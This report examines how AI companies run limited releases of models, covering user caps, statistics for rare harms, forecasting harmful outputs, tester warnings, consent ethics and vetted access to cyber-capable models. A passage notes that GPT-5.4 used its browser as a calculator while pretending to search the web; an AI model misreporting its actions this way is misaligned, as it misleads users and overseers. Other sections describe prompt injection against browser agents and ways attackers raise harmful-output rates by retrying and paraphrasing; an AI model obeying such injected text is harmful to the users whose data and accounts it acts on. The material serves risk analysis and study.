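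The Gemini app had about 350 million monthly users in March 2025, according to figures disclosed in Google's antitrust trial. Many of them probably never tried the experimental model, and Google did not announce how many did. Still, Google had offered the model to about 700 times as many people as the 500,000 its executives had discussed in 2022. Anthropic published test results even for its Chrome pilot, which started with 1,000 people.

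Who can join an experiment also matters. Anthropic chose the partners for Mythos Preview, and outsiders could see that the general public had no access. An experiment open to anyone with a free account has essentially the same audience as an official product.

When an experimental model is the default, users haven't chosen to test it and may not know they are doing so. Those who pick it from a menu have at least seen the label. Gemini 2.5 Pro does better in this respect because users of the app had to select it.

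Price is weaker evidence. A company that charges for a model evidently thinks it is good enough to sell, but the testers in the Chrome pilot were also paying subscribers, and Google reached many more people by making its model free. The company's advertising may be more useful evidence, because a company that presents a model as the best on the market can't easily argue that it is too unfinished for a report on its limitations.

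An experiment should have an end, either a date or a condition, such as a safeguard that the company has to finish first. In May 2026 Anthropic said its progress on stronger safeguards would let it offer models with hacking abilities comparable to Mythos to all customers within weeks (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks*, 2026). Google, by contrast, was still calling Bard an experiment seven months after launch. If a company has to publish a report only at general availability and can put that off indefinitely, it may never have to publish one. A deadline that runs from the first day the public can use the model would prevent this, while letting the company keep the experimental label for as long as it liked.

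## How many users to admit and what a cap can show

Anthropic's first Chrome pilot had 1,000 users, while Google discussed a limit of 500,000 in 2022. A company can watch 1,000 people closely, but a group that small will almost never run into a rare harm. With 500,000 users, the company will probably learn about the harm, but only because someone has suffered it.

### What a cap limits

A cap on users limits the number of conversations in which something can go wrong. If each user has 20 conversations with a prototype, 1,000 users have 20,000 conversations in total, and 500,000 users have 10 million. A harm that occurs once in 10,000 conversations would happen about twice in the smaller group and about 1,000 times in the larger one.

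A cap also keeps monitoring feasible. At two minutes each, 20,000 conversations would take about 670 hours to read, roughly a month's work for four people. Ten million would take one person more than 160 years of full-time work, so the company would have to rely on classifiers. When the harm is rare, even a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms in 10 million conversations, and the staff may have to find ten real cases among them.

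A small release is also easier to withdraw. The company can write to 1,000 testers individually, and few of them will depend on the prototype.

Capping the number of users does not limit exposure if each user can make unlimited requests. For example, 1,000 software developers who each send 10,000 automated requests produce as much traffic as 500,000 people who each have 20 conversations. Adding a rate limit, which restricts how many requests a user can make in an hour or a day, limits total use as well. It also slows down anyone trying thousands of versions of a forbidden request.

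### How companies admit users

Companies can cap the number of users in several ways, and each affects what they learn. A waitlist attracts enthusiasts. Invitations let the company choose experts or trusted customers, who may use the product differently from everyone else. A paid tier brings in people who already use the company's products heavily, while a regional release may test only one or two languages.

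| Date | Release | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | The two larger versions of GPT-2 | Partners working on AI and security |
| December 2022 | Google's planned prototypes | About 500,000 users, as one option |
| March 2023 | Bard | Waitlist for adults in the US and UK |
| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome, pilot | 1,000 Max subscribers |
| November 2025 | Claude for Chrome, beta | Everyone on the Max plan |
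| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | A closed network of partners |

Only the Google plan and the first Chrome pilot set the limit as a number of people. For the other releases, outsiders can't easily work out how much a trial without incidents would prove.

A careful company sets conditions, called a gate, that the release must meet before it moves to the next step and more people get it. It helps to write them down before the results come in, because afterwards it is tempting to accept whatever happened as good enough.

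Software companies have a well-developed version of this called the canary rollout. Engineers apply a change to a small share of the traffic, compare the results with those from the rest, and then expand the change or withdraw it. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes a faulty version of a web service that fails on 20% of requests. If engineers send it 5% of the traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. They have to track the two versions separately because the faulty one barely changes the overall failure rate.

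Google recommends running a canary for long enough, and with enough traffic, to get a representative mix of requests. Some faults appear only under heavy load, so a test in the middle of the night may miss them. Waze, the navigation app company, estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services (Davidovich and Chamley, *Canary analysis*). This is a company's estimate about its own systems, but it's plausible because Google found that software and configuration changes trigger most of its incidents.

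Companies typically pick the users for a canary release at random, so these users resemble the public more closely than volunteers do, but they may not know they are testing anything.

Canaries work best for faults that are frequent and easy for a computer to count. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice doesn't return an error code, as a failing web service usually does. Smaller losses of quality can also escape notice. In April 2026, Anthropic told its Claude models to keep their answers short. InfoQ (2026) reported that weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic reversed the change after four days. A company needs about 3,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in a model's success rate from 80% to 77%. A pilot with 1,000 users can supply that many, but someone has to measure whether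 the tasks succeeded.

Companies often set the size of each step by habit. Apple's App Store, for instance, offers developers a fixed seven-day schedule for updates. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, instead calculate each step from a budget for harm. The company decides in advance how much total harm it will accept and the maximum chance of exceeding that amount. If it accepts a 5% chance over five stages, it can allow about 1% for each. After each stage, an algorithm estimates the remaining budget and finds the largest next group that keeps the risk within the limit, which is zero users if the budget is used up.

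Li and colleagues' method measures damage by comparing people who received the new version with people who did not. It therefore suits harms common enough to change an average, like lost sales or complaints. A company can't use it to budget for a rare harm it has never seen.

### What it means to see no harm

Suppose a harm has the same probability p in every conversation, and the conversations are independent of one another. The chance that a single conversation goes well is 1 − p, and the chance that all n conversations go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the harm at least once is therefore:

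1 − (1 − p)^n

If the chance of harm in each conversation, p, is one in a million and each user has 20 conversations, a pilot with 1,000 users has about a 2% chance of revealing the harm. With 500,000 users, the company should expect about 10 cases, and the chance of seeing none is about 1 in 22,000. A release to a billion users would lead to about 20,000 cases.

The same formula also gives an upper limit on how common a harm could be if a company has seen no cases in n conversations. The usual convention is to find the rate p at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing no cases, by setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n conversations without a case, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n, which statisticians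 call the rule of three.

| Users | Conversations | Chance of seeing a one-in-a-million harm | Highest rate still plausible after zero cases | Cases this rate would cause among a billion users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 2% | 1 in 6,700 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 200,000 | 18% | 1 in 67,000 | 300,000 |
| 100,000 | 2 million | 86% | 1 in 670,000 | 30,000 |
| 500,000 | 10 million | Over 99.9% | 1 in 3.3 million | 6,000 |
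| 1 billion | 20 billion | Almost 100% | 1 in 6.7 billion | 3 |

The last column gives an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. If testers and the public use the product equally often, the limit doesn't depend on the figure of 20 conversations. It is three times the ratio of public users to testers. A billion users is 2,000 times 500,000, so a clean trial with 500,000 users is still consistent with up to 6,000 cases.

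### Why the true risk may be higher

These figures are the best a company can hope for, because real releases break the assumptions behind them.

Testers are not a random sample of the public. People who join a waitlist for an unfinished chatbot probably know more about its weaknesses than most people do, and may be less likely to take bad advice from it. Enthusiasts also like to try strange things, which can bias the results in the other direction.

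*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how much it matters that users are volunteers. The OpenAI researchers used two sets of earlier conversations to predict how often three GPT-5 models would misbehave. Their predictions were wrong by an average factor of 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of chats from people who agreed to share them in return for free access. The WildChat conversations were also older, from 2023 and 2024, so volunteering explains at most part of the difference. Errors of this size are small compared with the uncertainty in the table, but they are averages over many kinds of misbehaviour, and the bias for any one kind could be much larger.

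Harms also cluster in particular users. A chatbot might, for example, encourage delusions in one user out of 100,000, and do so in most of that person's conversations. A pilot with 1,000 users has a 1% chance of including such a person, however many conversations each user has. For a harm like this, the sample size n is the number of users, not the number of conversations. A pilot with 1,000 users that finds no cases rules out only rates above about 1 in 330 users.

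Attackers are a different problem because they try to raise p. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording also raised the chance that another model, Phi-4, would give harmful advice on spreading xenophobic attitudes, from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective of 25 paraphrases. Commercial products usually have more safeguards than these models, but attackers can retry and rephrase there too.

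A small pilot may not attract attackers. A criminal has little reason to hide instructions on a web page for a browser agent that only 1,000 people use, but might find it worthwhile once the agent has millions of users. The general release itself can therefore raise p.

The company never learns of many harms. A person who falls for a fake message from a bank usually can't tell whether an AI system wrote it, or which one. If the company learns of only one case in ten, the upper limit becomes ten times as high. A trial with 500,000 users and no known cases would then be consistent with up to 60,000 cases among a billion users, rather than 6,000.

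Williams and colleagues made a similar allowance when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4 and found none. The rule of three would have ruled out any new kind more common than about 1 in 230,000 conversations. But they assumed that their automated search was certain to detect a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds. This gave a limit of about 1 in 35,000, nearly seven times as high.

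Companies also keep changing their prototypes. *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, a 2021 paper on phased releases, notes that, strictly speaking, an updated feature should go through the whole process again. If a company retrains its chatbot halfway through a pilot, the earlier conversations are weaker evidence about the version it releases. Starting again after every small correction would be excessive, but a company shouldn't add up all the conversations as if they came from one product.

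### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

Researchers have looked for ways to learn more from a small test than whether the harm occurred. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a harmful answer. Even a query that the model usually refuses may have a small chance of producing one, because a language model can answer the same query differently each time.

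A release with more queries will probably include some that are more dangerous than any in the test. Jones and colleagues found that the highest elicitation probabilities rise in a fairly regular way as the number of queries grows. Their method has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one, work out the share S of queries that score higher, and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b.
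3. To forecast the most dangerous of n queries, set S to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert the score back into a probability.

The researchers tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous one among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the sizes they tried, the forecasts were that close in 72% of cases. Their method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

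An estimate within a factor of ten is useful if the alternative is not knowing whether a harm is possible, but it's too rough for choosing between a cap of 10,000 users and one of 50,000. Most of the experiments also measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this took little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers counted any answer that contained the key information. They predicted whether the most dangerous query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases.

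The method has mostly the same weaknesses as a pilot. Jones and colleagues drew their test queries and their "deployment" queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt. They extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from a pilot with 1,000 users to a billion users is a factor of a million. Still, a company could apply the method to queries from its pilot, running each one hundreds of times on its own computers to find dangerous ones without exposing more users.

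Running every query so many times is expensive. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing by collecting answers from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model, which produces harmful answers more often. They weighted each answer by the probability that the original model would produce it, divided by the probability that the copy would. The weighted average estimates how often the original gives a harmful answer. With 500 answers, they could estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000. The technique requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it on its own prototype, but outsiders usually cannot.

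In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) developed a method that needs only the model's answers. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated the probability of extremely long or repetitive output, which wastes computing power. However, they used artificial prompts and warned that the results do not show how often such output would occur in real use.

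Williams and colleagues at OpenAI came closer to real use by replaying old conversations. They took conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The predicted rates were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. For forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests with difficult prompts.

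These are good results for a method that exposes nobody to the new model. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor. The worst prediction was for a fault in which the model used its browser as a calculator while pretending to search the web. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high, mainly because the simulated environment differed from the real one. A limited release can also show what people will ask of a model with new abilities, which old conversations can't, so there is good reason to run one even after a successful simulation.

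All forecasts of rare behaviour depend on a small number of extreme results, which can be misleading. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, studied how quickly a model's most toxic answers become rarer as toxicity increases. With 2,000 prompts, adding random noise to the model's input seemed to change that rate greatly. With 30,000 prompts, the effect was about 30 times smaller and practically disappeared. Zhou's pilot used the 100 most extreme answers for each estimate, while Jones and colleagues, who studied a different quantity, used ten.

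When a company decides whether to release a product, underestimating a risk is usually worse than overestimating it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) introduces a way to score forecasts that can penalise underestimates more heavily. A company that used such a penalty to choose its forecasting method would delay some harmless products, but it would be less likely to release a dangerous one because a test happened to miss the danger.

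### Choosing the size

If a harm occurs in a fraction p of conversations, a company needs about 3/p conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. It should expect about three cases in that many conversations, whether the harm is common or extremely rare. If the company notices only one case in ten, it needs ten times as many conversations for the same chance of noticing the harm, and should expect about 30 cases to occur in them.

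This is easy to accept for a chatbot that gets a historical date wrong, but not for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, where even one case could kill thousands of people. No cap is both small enough to prevent such a harm and large enough to show that it won't happen. The company has to get its evidence before the release, from red-teaming, forecasts and tests of its safeguards, and shouldn't treat a pilot without incidents as proof of safety.

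Most harms fall between these two, and for them it makes sense to raise the cap gradually. The 2021 paper on phased releases separates the early, small steps, which limit risk, from a later step in which half the users get the new version. An even split gives the most accurate measurement of the new version's effects, but it also exposes half the users to any fault.

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for an adjustable cap. In its economic model, a company learns about a technology both by using it more widely and by waiting. Wider use reveals more but can cause lasting harm, while waiting delays the benefits. The company also cares less about harm to others than society does. The paper proves that a regulator gets the best guaranteed result by setting a maximum scale for each period and revising it as evidence arrives, while leaving the company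 free to expand more slowly. It assumes that the scale can't be reduced once it has grown, which is too pessimistic for a chatbot on a company's own servers but about right for a model whose weights people have downloaded.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's model shows why time matters separately from scale, though it does not specify how many users to admit. Releasing a chatbot to half a million people for a week will reveal many rare mistakes, but not whether some users would become dependent on it after six months.

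Google's 500,000 users were a reasonable number for finding rare false or offensive answers, but too many to start with. If 1,000 users had held 20 conversations each, they would probably have revealed any fault that occurs more often than once in 6,700 conversations. Google could have fixed those faults before admitting another 499,000 people to look for rarer ones.

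## What testers are told and what a warning can do

Along with the cap, Google's executives discussed putting a warning on their prototypes. A warning can help people decide whether to take part in a test and can make them more careful during it. Companies now tell testers a good deal more than they did in 2022, which helps them decide. There is much less evidence that warnings make people more careful.

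### Chatbot warnings in 2022 and 2023

In August 2022, Google opened a waitlist for AI Test Kitchen, an app for trying its prototype chatbot LaMDA, and began by admitting small groups in the United States. Google warned them that LaMDA "may display inaccurate or inappropriate content", according to ZDNET's *Google opens up its experimental AI chatbot for public testing*. People signing up had to promise not to enter personal information about themselves or anyone else.

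When Google extended the app to New Zealand, it gave more detail, saying that LaMDA could stereotype people by gender or cultural background and that its protections had reduced this risk but not eliminated it. Testers could rate each reply as nice, offensive, off topic or untrue, so reporting a fault took one tap. Google also limited testers to three demos, and the one that allowed the most open conversation was only about dogs.

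Meta opened its own chatbot, BlenderBot 3, to Americans in the same month. It warned that the chatbot might "forget" it was a bot and might "say things we are not proud of", ZDNET reported. BlenderBot 3 did tell people that Donald Trump was still president, according to Silicon Republic's *Google opens its AI Test Kitchen* (2022), and it made racist statements, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google to host public tests of AI that engineer alleged was sentient* (2022). Meta had put fewer limits on the conversation than Google. Restricting a chatbot to talking about dogs probably prevents offensive answers better than any warning, but it also makes the test much less useful.

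When Google launched Bard in March 2023, it put a warning under the query box that answers might be inaccurate or offensive and did not represent Google's views. Users could see this warning whenever they typed a question, whereas people read a sign-up form once at most. But the part about Google's views protects the company's reputation and doesn't help users spot wrong answers.

### Warnings for agents

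Agents need different warnings because they act on a user's behalf. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "experimental" and advised people to give it only the access a task required. Attackers might trick the agent "in ways we can't predict", he said, according to The Decoder. OpenAI later said that an attack on the agent in its Atlas browser could, for example, forward a sensitive email, send money or delete files. It also conceded that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", Fortune (2025) reported.

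OpenAI combined these warnings with controls. It describes a logged-out mode, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts, and a Watch Mode for sensitive sites, in which the agent pauses if the user switches to another tab. The company's security chief recommended staying logged in only for narrow tasks on very trusted sites. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, worried that OpenAI's talk of layered defences could give people a false sense of security, since a determined attacker would still get through.

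Anthropic was more specific about the testers it wanted for its Chrome pilot. It asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting for them and whose computers held nothing safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. Its guide for current users, *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, is far longer than the warnings of 2022.

| | AI Test Kitchen, 2022 | Claude in Chrome, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Inaccurate or inappropriate content, including stereotypes | Hidden instructions that make Claude leak data or take actions the user didn't want |
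| Likelihood | No figure | Under 0.08% of attacks succeed in internal tests |
| Data | Users must not enter personal information | Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in |
| Reporting faults | A rating for each reply | Feedback options in the chat |

The figure of 0.08% is an improvement on "may", but it's easy to misread. It is the share of attacks that succeed, so users can't work out their own risk without also knowing how often they will be attacked, which nobody can tell them. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had a 0.08% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts would be about 55%. The test used known attack techniques, and Anthropic warns that new ones may appear.

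Some of the advice is also difficult to follow. Anthropic strongly advises against using the extension on sites that contain other people's personal information, which would rule out almost any email account. Yet when it announced the pilot, it said its staff had found early versions useful for drafting email replies. The guide recommends reviewing Claude's proposed actions before approving them, but in the newer version of the side panel, the default setting lets Claude screen its own actions and stop only when something looks risky. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes a general version of this problem, in which the company that posts the disclaimer also markets the product. Marketing can undo the scepticism the disclaimer is supposed to create.

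### The terms behind a preview

Testers also agree to a contract, which probably few of them read. Software companies commonly supply previews "as is", meaning that the customer accepts the product with any faults and gets no warranty. Google Cloud and Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, have done this for years, and both exclude previews from the service guarantees that cover their finished products. Microsoft also usefully warns in its preview terms that a preview may have weaker privacy and security measures than usual. Testers learn very little from the "as is" clause itself, because OpenAI and Anthropic have used the same words in consumer terms that cover their official products.

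Confidentiality agreements, such as those Google Cloud may require of early testers, protect a company's plans from competitors, but they can also stop a tester from warning other people about a dangerous fault. The public then has to rely on the company to disclose it.

The terms on data affect whether testers can take back what they have said. People who used AI Test Kitchen could delete their data while they had a demo open. Once they closed it, Google stored the data in a form that no longer showed who had provided it. This is good for privacy, but it meant that Google could not delete the data of testers who later decided to stop taking part.

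Screenshots from Claude in Chrome become part of the conversation, and Anthropic can keep copies in its records of automatic safety checks. The agreement under which Anthropic handles patient data for health organisations does not cover the extension, even if an organisation turns it on. Anthropic also forbids some uses of the extension, such as trading stocks and collecting images of people's faces.

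The guide states that users "remain responsible for all browser actions taken by Claude" on their behalf, including messages and purchases. This is reasonable if someone tells Claude to buy the wrong flight, but harder to defend if an attacker's hidden text makes Claude send a message the user never asked for, because the user may have had no chance to prevent it. A court might not enforce the clause in such a case, but a tester who reads it may well assume that complaining is pointless.

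### How often people see a warning

Chatbots have become much less likely to include a warning when they answer medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times. It counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. The only 2022 model included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

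These figures leave out some warnings that people do see. Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor, and they could not count a permanent warning in the chat window because they used the models through the developer interface. Even in 2022, the disclaimers were oddly distributed, appearing in 81% of the answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions, where a confident mistake can be very dangerous.

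In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggested a commercial reason for the decline. Without a disclaimer, he said, people worry less about false medical advice and so use the product more. The decline may also have a more innocent explanation, which is that better models need fewer warnings. Sharma and colleagues did find, in a parallel test with medical images, that the more accurate models gave fewer disclaimers.

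Researchers know less about how often people notice an on-screen warning. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) offers a little evidence from an exploratory survey of 52 people, who rated short passages of advice with and without disclaimers. Moving the disclaimer to the top or printing it in bold did not significantly change how much people said it influenced them. But people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, so this question can't have measured much. Some participants took a disclaimer about AI as a sign of honesty and trusted the information more.

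Many people who rarely check answers already know that they should. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) surveyed 1,500 people in the US and UK and found that 89.5% felt checking a chatbot was their responsibility, but 35.5% of users rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident. F-Secure sells security software, so it has an interest in such findings. If they are roughly right, most people would learn nothing new from another reminder that chatbots make mistakes.

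### Whether warnings change what people do

Blanchard and colleagues distinguish three effects a warning might have. People may become sceptical of an answer, check it, or rely on it less when they make a decision. Someone can be sceptical and still do what the chatbot suggests, so a survey about trust doesn't show whether a warning protects anyone.

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a general warning on 186 medical students. Each student diagnosed three ambiguous cases and then read an argument for the other diagnosis, attributed to ChatGPT. Half of them also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The students changed their diagnosis 15.3% of the time without the warning and 15.9% of the time with it.

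The study's title is a little stronger than its evidence. The margin of error was so wide that the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people gave advice in earlier studies, so the warning had little trust to reduce. A warning might work better on people who believe nearly everything a chatbot tells them.

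*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on whether more specific warnings work better. The researchers asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified, whatever the user had done. One group saw no label and another saw "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group read that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth also read that this had been shown to harm relationships and well-being. The labels stayed on the screen throughout the conversation.

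The plain AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome. The two specific warnings slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations depending on the measure. But people who saw the warnings were about as convinced that they had been in the right as people who saw no label, and they were no more willing to apologise or make amends. The longer warning could still have had a small benefit, reducing people's belief that they were right by up to 0.20 standard deviations, but a much larger reduction is unlikely.

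Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, found that a disclaimer helped people decide when to rely on a language model's advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test, saw the model's advice, and could then change their answers. Some saw a sentence reminding them to verify the information. Among people whose first answer differed from the model's, those who saw the reminder followed good advice 71% of the time, compared with 66% for those who didn't, and rejected bad advice 56% of the time, compared with 44%.

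Bo and colleagues measured overall performance by dividing the rate at which people followed good advice by the rate at which they followed bad advice. A ratio of 1 means that people followed both equally often and so couldn't tell them apart. The reminder raised the ratio from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant increase (p = 0.04), but didn't significantly improve it when participants estimated the number of beans in a jar. One significant result among many comparisons is modest evidence. Participants also answered each question themselves before seeing the advice, which probably made them think harder about it than most chatbot users do. Bo and colleagues suspect that a fixed disclaimer works best on new users and that people learn to ignore it over time.

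Helping people check an answer seems to work better than telling them to check it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers. In a review, Blanchard and colleagues similarly found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they examined. Descriptions of where a particular system tends to fail looked more promising, though few studies have tested them.

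A company running a limited release could describe the prototype's specific failures to testers, because it has usually just tested the prototype itself. Before Google launched Bard, the chatbot gave employees dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. If Google had warned testers that Bard gives confident but sometimes deadly instructions for physical activities, they would have known what to check. Such a warning would also have embarrassed Google, which may be one reason companies prefer general warnings.

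### A warning as consent

A warning may still make a risk acceptable, despite the results of these experiments. A skier who reads that a slope is icy and goes down it anyway has accepted the danger, even if the sign doesn't help them ski better. The participants had already agreed to take part, so the results don't show whether a warning would have led some of them to stay away.

The best case for Google's plan is that an adult who joins a waitlist to try an unfinished chatbot, knowing that it may give false or offensive answers, has little reason to complain about an ordinary wrong answer. The company may fairly ask that person to bear some of the risk. The argument is weaker for rarer and more serious harms that the warning didn't mention, and it fails if the company knew about a particular danger and left it out of the warning.

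The philosopher Ibo van de Poel doubts that consent is enough, even with a better warning. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he treats the introduction of any technology with little operating experience as an experiment on society. He compared three codes of ethics for research on people, including the Nuremberg Code, and adapted their rules into 16 conditions for a responsible experiment, which are based on four principles from medical ethics.

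| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Learn by other reasonable means first; monitor the risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up gradually; stay flexible and avoid becoming locked in; don't undermine society's resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
| Respecting autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
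| Justice | Exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; make harm reversible or compensate for it |

Van de Poel requires the subjects to be informed but does not require each of them to consent. It may be impossible to identify everyone a new technology could affect, and requiring consent from all of them would give each person a veto, however much everyone else stood to gain. The information people would need to decide properly may not exist yet either. He therefore replaces individual consent with collective approval, and adds the right to withdraw and the conditions on justice so that a majority can't sacrifice a few people for its own benefit.

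The Chrome pilot meets many of these conditions. Anthropic ran its own tests first, blocked some risky sites, started with 1,000 people and told them how often attacks had succeeded. Testers could leave by removing the extension, but they had no formal say in whether the pilot should continue, and no democratic body approved it. Anthropic's current guide doesn't offer compensation for harm, and its clause on responsibility places responsibility on users.

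Van de Poel does not intend the conditions as a checklist, and other moral reasons can override any of them. It would be unreasonable to require a parliament to approve a chatbot that talks about dogs, but a legislature could set general rules in advance for prototypes that could seriously harm outsiders. This would provide some democratic approval without a vote on every pilot. Google's 2022 plan had a cap, a warning and a model the company could switch off, so it did reasonably well on containment and stopping. The accounts of the plan do not mention any way for outsiders to influence it.

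### People a warning can't protect

Third parties never see the warning, and they can't withdraw from a test they don't know about. In *Prototype Ethics*, Mollen (2025) finds the same problem in tests of self-driving cars on public roads and predictive policing in city streets. He argues that researchers often can't respect informed consent or the right to withdraw without severely changing such tests, and that real-world tests therefore need their own ethical rules.

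A company can ask testers to protect other people, as Google did when it made them promise not to enter anyone's personal information. This may reduce accidents, but it doesn't give those people a choice. Promises and warnings also won't stop a tester who wants to cause harm. Someone who plans to write scam messages with a prototype can accept a warning that its output may be misleading and write them anyway.

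Children see warnings but are less able to judge what they are accepting. Lawmakers in California and New York have considered labels for chatbots partly to protect minors. Ibrahim and colleagues note that recent proposals focus on the plain AI disclosure, which had no effect in their experiment. Most of their participants were between 25 and 44, so teenagers might respond differently, but there is no obvious reason to expect them to be more careful. Google's rule that Bard users had to be 18 protected minors better than the line under the query box, to the extent that Google could check ages.

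The warning itself may harm people in distress. WUWM (2026) reported that Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, argues that reminding lonely or depressed users that they are not talking to a human could make them feel worse. She and a colleague also think such reminders could encourage people to share intimate secrets without the legal protection they would have with a doctor. These are arguments, not experimental results. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that none of their labels reduced people's feeling that the chatbot understood and cared for them, and for an isolated person, that feeling may be the main reason to keep talking. A company that expects such people among its testers has to change how the prototype behaves, because it can't rely on them to distrust the chatbot's sympathy.

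## Vetted users and versions with safeguards lifted

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI turned to trusted access for their models' most dangerous abilities because warnings can't stop someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers. Under trusted access, the companies vet users before lifting some of the safeguards for them.

In cybersecurity, defenders and attackers often ask for the same thing, so blocking dangerous requests for everyone would block defenders too. To find out whether a flaw in a hospital's software is serious, a defender may need an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to try on a copy of the system. An attacker needs the same program. A classifier that reads only the conversation often can't tell the two apart, so it has to allow both requests or block both. Many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models by August, according to Axios'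 *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Vetting gives the company information about the user that the request doesn't contain.

### Project Glasswing and Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years.

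Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, and promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The partners were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

Developers made most earlier limited releases to learn about their products. Anthropic wanted to learn from Glasswing too, but its main aim was to give defenders a head start before attackers had models of similar ability. When a partner fixes a flaw in a web browser, everyone who uses the browser is safer. A limited release can therefore reduce third-party harm as well as risk causing it.

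On 2 June Anthropic admitted another 150 organisations, from industries such as power and healthcare, which brought the total to about 200. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name them. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is a good reason to help an organisation, but it is little evidence of whether its staff can be trusted with the model.

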